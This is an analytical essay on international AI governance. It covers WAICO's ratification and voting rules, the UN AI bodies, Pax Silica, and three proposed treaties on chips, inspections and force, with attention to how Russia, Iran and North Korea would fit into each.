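By November, China counted 38 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), but the agreement takes effect only when three states have ratified it. Xinhua reported that China's legislature approved it on 6 November. China was the first founding member to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and no other ratification is publicly known. President Xi Jinping's July announcement that WAICO had come into being, reported in Mchunu's blog post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026), was therefore legally premature.

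According to Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, any state may apply to join, and the agreement sets no conditions for admission, though the Council must approve each application. Magliveras also writes that the Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, with at least two-thirds of all members attending. Neither Russia nor Iran could therefore block a decision alone. If all 38 founding members joined and voted, blocking a decision would take 13 votes.

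The countries that ratify first could have much more influence. With only three members, two would be enough for a meeting, and if one of them abstained, the other could decide alone. The Council still has to write its rules of procedure and financial regulations, so Russia would have a large say in both if it ratified early.

A member can leave WAICO by giving at least a year's notice, and must still meet the obligations it took on while it belonged. The NPT requires only three months' notice, but leaving WAICO would matter much less because its members do not have to open anything to inspectors. For the same reason, outsiders will learn nothing more about Russia's data centres after it ratifies. WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and its tasks are to match suppliers with users, train people, coordinate national rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source work.

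WAICO could still affect the rules that other countries follow. Magliveras thinks it might adopt binding principles without negotiating another treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to ignore them. Russia and Iran, but not the United States, would have helped write those principles.

### UN bodies and invited guests

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and assess research on the effects of AI. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for all UN members, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. It first met in July 2026.

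The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Ukraine abstained because one of the experts, Andrei Neznamov, is Russian. Ukraine has less reason to worry about his role than about Alexey Ferapontov's post at the IAEA, because he is one of 40 members of a UN panel that writes a non-binding report, and he sees no confidential inspection files.

Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American opposition is a bigger problem for the panel than Russian membership, since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Magliveras also notes that neither UN body can make binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty. The UN has been able to include all three states partly because neither body imposes obligations on them.

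Hosts of AI summits choose which countries to invite. Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit in 2023 but not Russia, Iran or North Korea. South Korea did not invite Russia to its September 2024 summit in Seoul on military uses of AI. About 60 countries endorsed that summit's non-binding "blueprint for action". China attended but did not endorse it.

The Seoul summit left Russia out and avoided the kind of obstruction that Russia practised at the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva. But the summit's blueprint places no limits on Russia, which uses AI-guided drones in Ukraine, and China did not support the blueprint even with Russia absent.

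The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. It had expelled Russia in March 2022, so Russia took no part in the negotiations. A non-member that took no part can join only by invitation, and every party to the treaty has to agree. Any party could therefore block Russia, whereas a single WAICO member cannot block an applicant supported by two-thirds of those voting.

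### Pax Silica and the price of exclusion

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to protect the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have not joined. The declaration is not a treaty, and it does not limit AI training or provide for inspections.

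Pax Silica changes little for the three states directly, because American export controls already deny them advanced chips. It matters more for countries that trade with both sides. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has been a transit point for Western electronics bound for Russia, and it now has more reason to check where its chips end up.

Kazakhstan has links to both sides, since it signed the WAICO agreement and one of its companies is ordering Nvidia chips. If an AI agency made Kazakhstan choose between those chips and its Russian customers, it would probably choose the chips. The choice would be less clear if WAICO could offer good Chinese chips.

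A rival organisation weakens an agency's offer even if the rival's benefits are smaller. Suppose an agency's technology and training are worth 10 points a year to a government, and the burden of inspections takes away 4. The government gains 6 points by joining. If a rival offers 7 of the same 10 points without inspections, the agency adds only 3, which is less than the burden of its inspections, so the government stays out. The agency would have to offer something the rival could not, or make its inspections less burdensome.

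WAICO offers far less than 7 points out of 10. It has no chips of its own, and Chinese companies need nearly all the chips that Huawei makes. Anyone can download Chinese open-weight models without joining. For now, WAICO mainly gives Russia and Iran a place to meet potential partners and evidence that they are not isolated.

How much a country loses by being outside the agency therefore depends mostly on China. If China stays outside an American-led agency, it can supply chips to the countries the agency turns away, and it will be better able to do so as its chips improve. If China helps lead the agency, a government that refuses to join has no other source of advanced chips. The draft treaties are based on different assumptions about China's role.

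### Three designs for dealing with those who refuse

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify how well each country oversees AI. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would reserve the best chips for countries that comply with an AI agency. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want to halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI everywhere, as they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

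| | What a government must do | What it gets | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Regulate civilian AI to an agreed standard | Trade in AI products and chips | Members refuse goods made with its AI, and may withhold chips |
| Belfield | Meet the agency's safeguards and keep track of its chips | The most advanced chips | No such chips until it complies |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban large training runs, restrict research and put most AI chips under inspection | Use of monitored chips, and security | No chips, then sanctions, and force as a last resort if it seems to be building superintelligence |

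### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would check governments rather than companies. Each government would license and supervise its own AI developers, and the organisation would judge whether it did so properly. Belfield contrasts this with the agency he proposes, which would check individual companies and data centres, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants.

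Members would enforce certification by banning imports of goods that uncertified countries had made with the help of AI. They could also ban exports of specialised hardware to those countries. A country might need to apply both bans to keep its own certificate. Each new member would make staying out more expensive, as happened with the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

Russia might find this design the easiest to accept, because Russian officials would do most of the inspecting. That is also its main weakness, since a regulator in Moscow could stop a careless company but would not report a secret project run by its own government. The design also covers only civilian AI, so Russia could keep the military work at Moscow State University out of it.

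Russia's conduct in aviation shows how it may react if it fails such a test. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which Trager and colleagues use as a model, audits how well governments oversee air safety. In 2022 Russia kept hundreds of aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies and put them on its own register. The organisation issued a safety warning about Russia's oversight, the EU barred Russian airlines, and the United States lowered Russia's safety rating. Russia continued to fly the planes at home and to countries that still accepted them.

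An import ban would also be hard to apply to these three economies. Russia sells mostly oil, gas, metals and grain, and customs officers could not tell whether AI had helped produce a barrel of oil. China buys nearly all of Iran's exported oil and accounts for most of North Korea's trade. A ban would hurt Iran and North Korea only if China enforced it, and China is unlikely to give up cheap Iranian oil to penalize Iran for lacking a good AI regulator.

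### Chips for those who comply

Belfield expects the agency he proposes to begin with US allies and without China, because of the wider rivalry between the United States and China, China's objections to American chip controls, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. Russia, Iran and North Korea would start outside for similar reasons, but his agreement would offer them a way to join, which the current export controls do not.

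The agreement would grow in stages:

- Each advanced chip would get its own identity number, and a registry would record every sale. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
- Auditors would check random samples of chips. If one was missing, the last registered holder would be responsible.
- Manufacturers would build security features into new chips.
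- Members would stop selling to countries outside the agency.

One of the security features would show where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than five milliseconds, the chip must be less than 500 kilometres away. A chip smuggled from Germany to Iran could not reply to a server in Germany that quickly.

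Other features could make it less risky to sell chips to a hostile member. Chips with slow connections between them could run finished models but would be poorly suited to large training runs. Chips could also slow down or stop unless the supplier regularly renewed a digital permit. If Iran expelled inspectors, the supplier could let the permits expire, so Iran could not leave the agency with working chips.

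These features would need to withstand attack by a government that possessed the chips. Today's chips probably would not, according to Scher and colleagues. They cite an estimate that good protection against a capable state that feared being caught would take two to five years to develop. A state that had already expelled the inspectors would have less reason to be cautious.

In 2024, Belfield answered several objections, including that a ban encourages smuggling and helps China's own chip industry. He replied that the existing export controls had the same effects, that smuggling was fairly small, and that China was years or decades from making its own supply. The first point still holds, but smuggling has since grown and Huawei already makes chips in quantity.

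Another objection is that the agreement would divide the world into countries that are allowed a powerful technology and countries that are not, as critics say the NPT does. Belfield accepts that this is a risk. The division would be less permanent than the NPT's, because any country could qualify for chips by complying, while the NPT limits nuclear-weapon status to countries that tested a bomb before 1967.

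For the three states, however, complying would not be enough to get chips, because Western governments withhold them mainly for reasons other than AI safety. The promise of chips would be credible to Russia only if the governments that control exports agreed in advance to let it have some while other disputes continued.

### A worldwide halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. They think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, companies elsewhere might take a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that the halt has to cover every country.

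The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The Council would decide by consensus, and its members would pay the regular budget. Without a seat, Russia could not block decisions or do much harm by withholding money. But the Council could admit others, and Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council to join only if it suits them. Russia could demand a seat as a condition for joining, which would give it a veto because decisions require consensus.

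The draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

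These limits would affect Russia at once, unlike a ban on runs larger than those of 2025. Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer, if repaired, could carry out 10²⁴ operations in about two months. It has about 30 times as much compute as the draft allows outside monitored facilities. Under the draft, every supercomputer is a covered cluster, so Moscow State University's MSU-270 would need monitoring too. Military and intelligence sites would not be exempt, though they could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic checks.

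Each member would have to declare its clusters within 120 days, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors or instruments would monitor the declared sites continuously. If someone suspected a hidden site, the Council could order a challenge inspection, and the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

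The same rules would favour the two leading powers. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each veto a challenge inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused government has no vote on such an inspection. The draft gives American and Chinese inspectors a say over each other's medium-sized training runs, but Russia would have to accept inspections without being able to demand them of the United States and China on equal terms.

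Iran would have a more serious objection. The draft would require the coalition's technical staff to pass everything they collected to the American and Chinese governments, including the locations of Iran's data centres. Iran already withholds the location of its enriched uranium from the IAEA, partly for fear of an attack.

The main inducement to join is access to chips. Members could normally buy AI chips and chipmaking machines from each other, but would normally refuse to sell them to anyone else. Non-members would need permission to buy even many ordinary processors. They could still rent monitored chips abroad, though Scher and colleagues would consider banning that too. Russia's greatest loss from staying out would be China as a possible supplier. Staying out would make less difference to North Korea, since UN sanctions already ban sales of computers to it.

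A government could also accept inspections without joining. Scher and colleagues suggest this for Taiwan, which lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites without being a party to the NPT. The monitoring of North Korea's reactor after 1994 worked similarly.

A member that wanted to leave the coalition would have to give a year's notice and then surrender or disable its AI clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. This rule is meant to stop a country from building up its hardware as a member and then using it freely after leaving. It could also discourage countries from joining if they think they might want to leave one day, because a country that never joined would have no such duty. It would still face the trade ban and the threat of force, however.

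### The danger of war

The draft lets members use force against any country, whether or not it has joined, if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may then sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. They must explain each attack publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat has gone. They may not use force to change a government or take territory.

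The threshold for force is lower than this suggests, because one definition in the draft creates a presumption that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. A banned run could be smaller than the training runs that produced many models anyone could download in 2025. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacking government would be the first to judge whether it was.

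Small clusters are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Yet by their figures, a cluster of 100 could reach the banned level in 117 days.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if hidden clusters were rare. Suppose intelligence agencies examine 100 suspicious buildings in a closed country, and two contain a banned cluster. If the agencies recognise 90 per cent of real clusters and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other buildings, they will report about seven clusters, and about five of those reports will be false. Inspectors could check the reports in a member state. If a country kept inspectors out, other governments would have to decide whether to attack it without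 knowing which reports were true.

The legal basis is doubtful too. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is very different from either. Coalition members would promise not to retaliate against one another for a permitted strike, but Russia would have made no such promise if it had stayed out.

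The Council would review each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States could block a finding that an American attack was unjustified, and China could do the same for a Chinese one.

The threat would also affect the three states unequally. Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, so bombing their data centres could start a nuclear war. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex in October 2026 did not start one, but Ukraine was already at war with Russia and has no nuclear weapons, so a strike by the United States or China would be a much greater escalation. Iran would be the easiest to attack because it has no nuclear weapons, and it could conclude that it needed them to protect its data centres as well as its government.

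Scher and colleagues reply that governments will act against a threat to their survival whether or not a treaty permits it. They argue that clear rules make the threat of such action more effective and make abuse easier to prevent. They also consider the alternative worse, since even one superintelligence built outside the agreement would be "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange".

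That comparison could justify great risks if a data centre were likely to produce a superintelligence. It is much less convincing for a cluster of 100 chips in Russia or Iran that is far behind the leading companies. The limits are low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and because better methods make the same amount of training more powerful each year. This uncertainty is a good reason to inspect small clusters but a weaker reason to bomb them, because the risk of war is also uncertain and could be larger.

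In the draft, Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes of June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as evidence that states are willing to take such action, without claiming that it will always work. After the strikes on Iran, however, the IAEA lost track of the country's enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could likewise destroy the known chips and leave outsiders with less information about the rest.

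Some of the paper's other suggestions would reduce the need for force. Members could fit their clusters with switches that let other countries shut them down permanently, or keep important data centres in third countries that could seize them if the owner left the agreement. Both measures would have to be in place before a dispute began, so they could restrain Russia or Iran if either joined and later reneged, but not North Korea if it had never allowed access to its computers.
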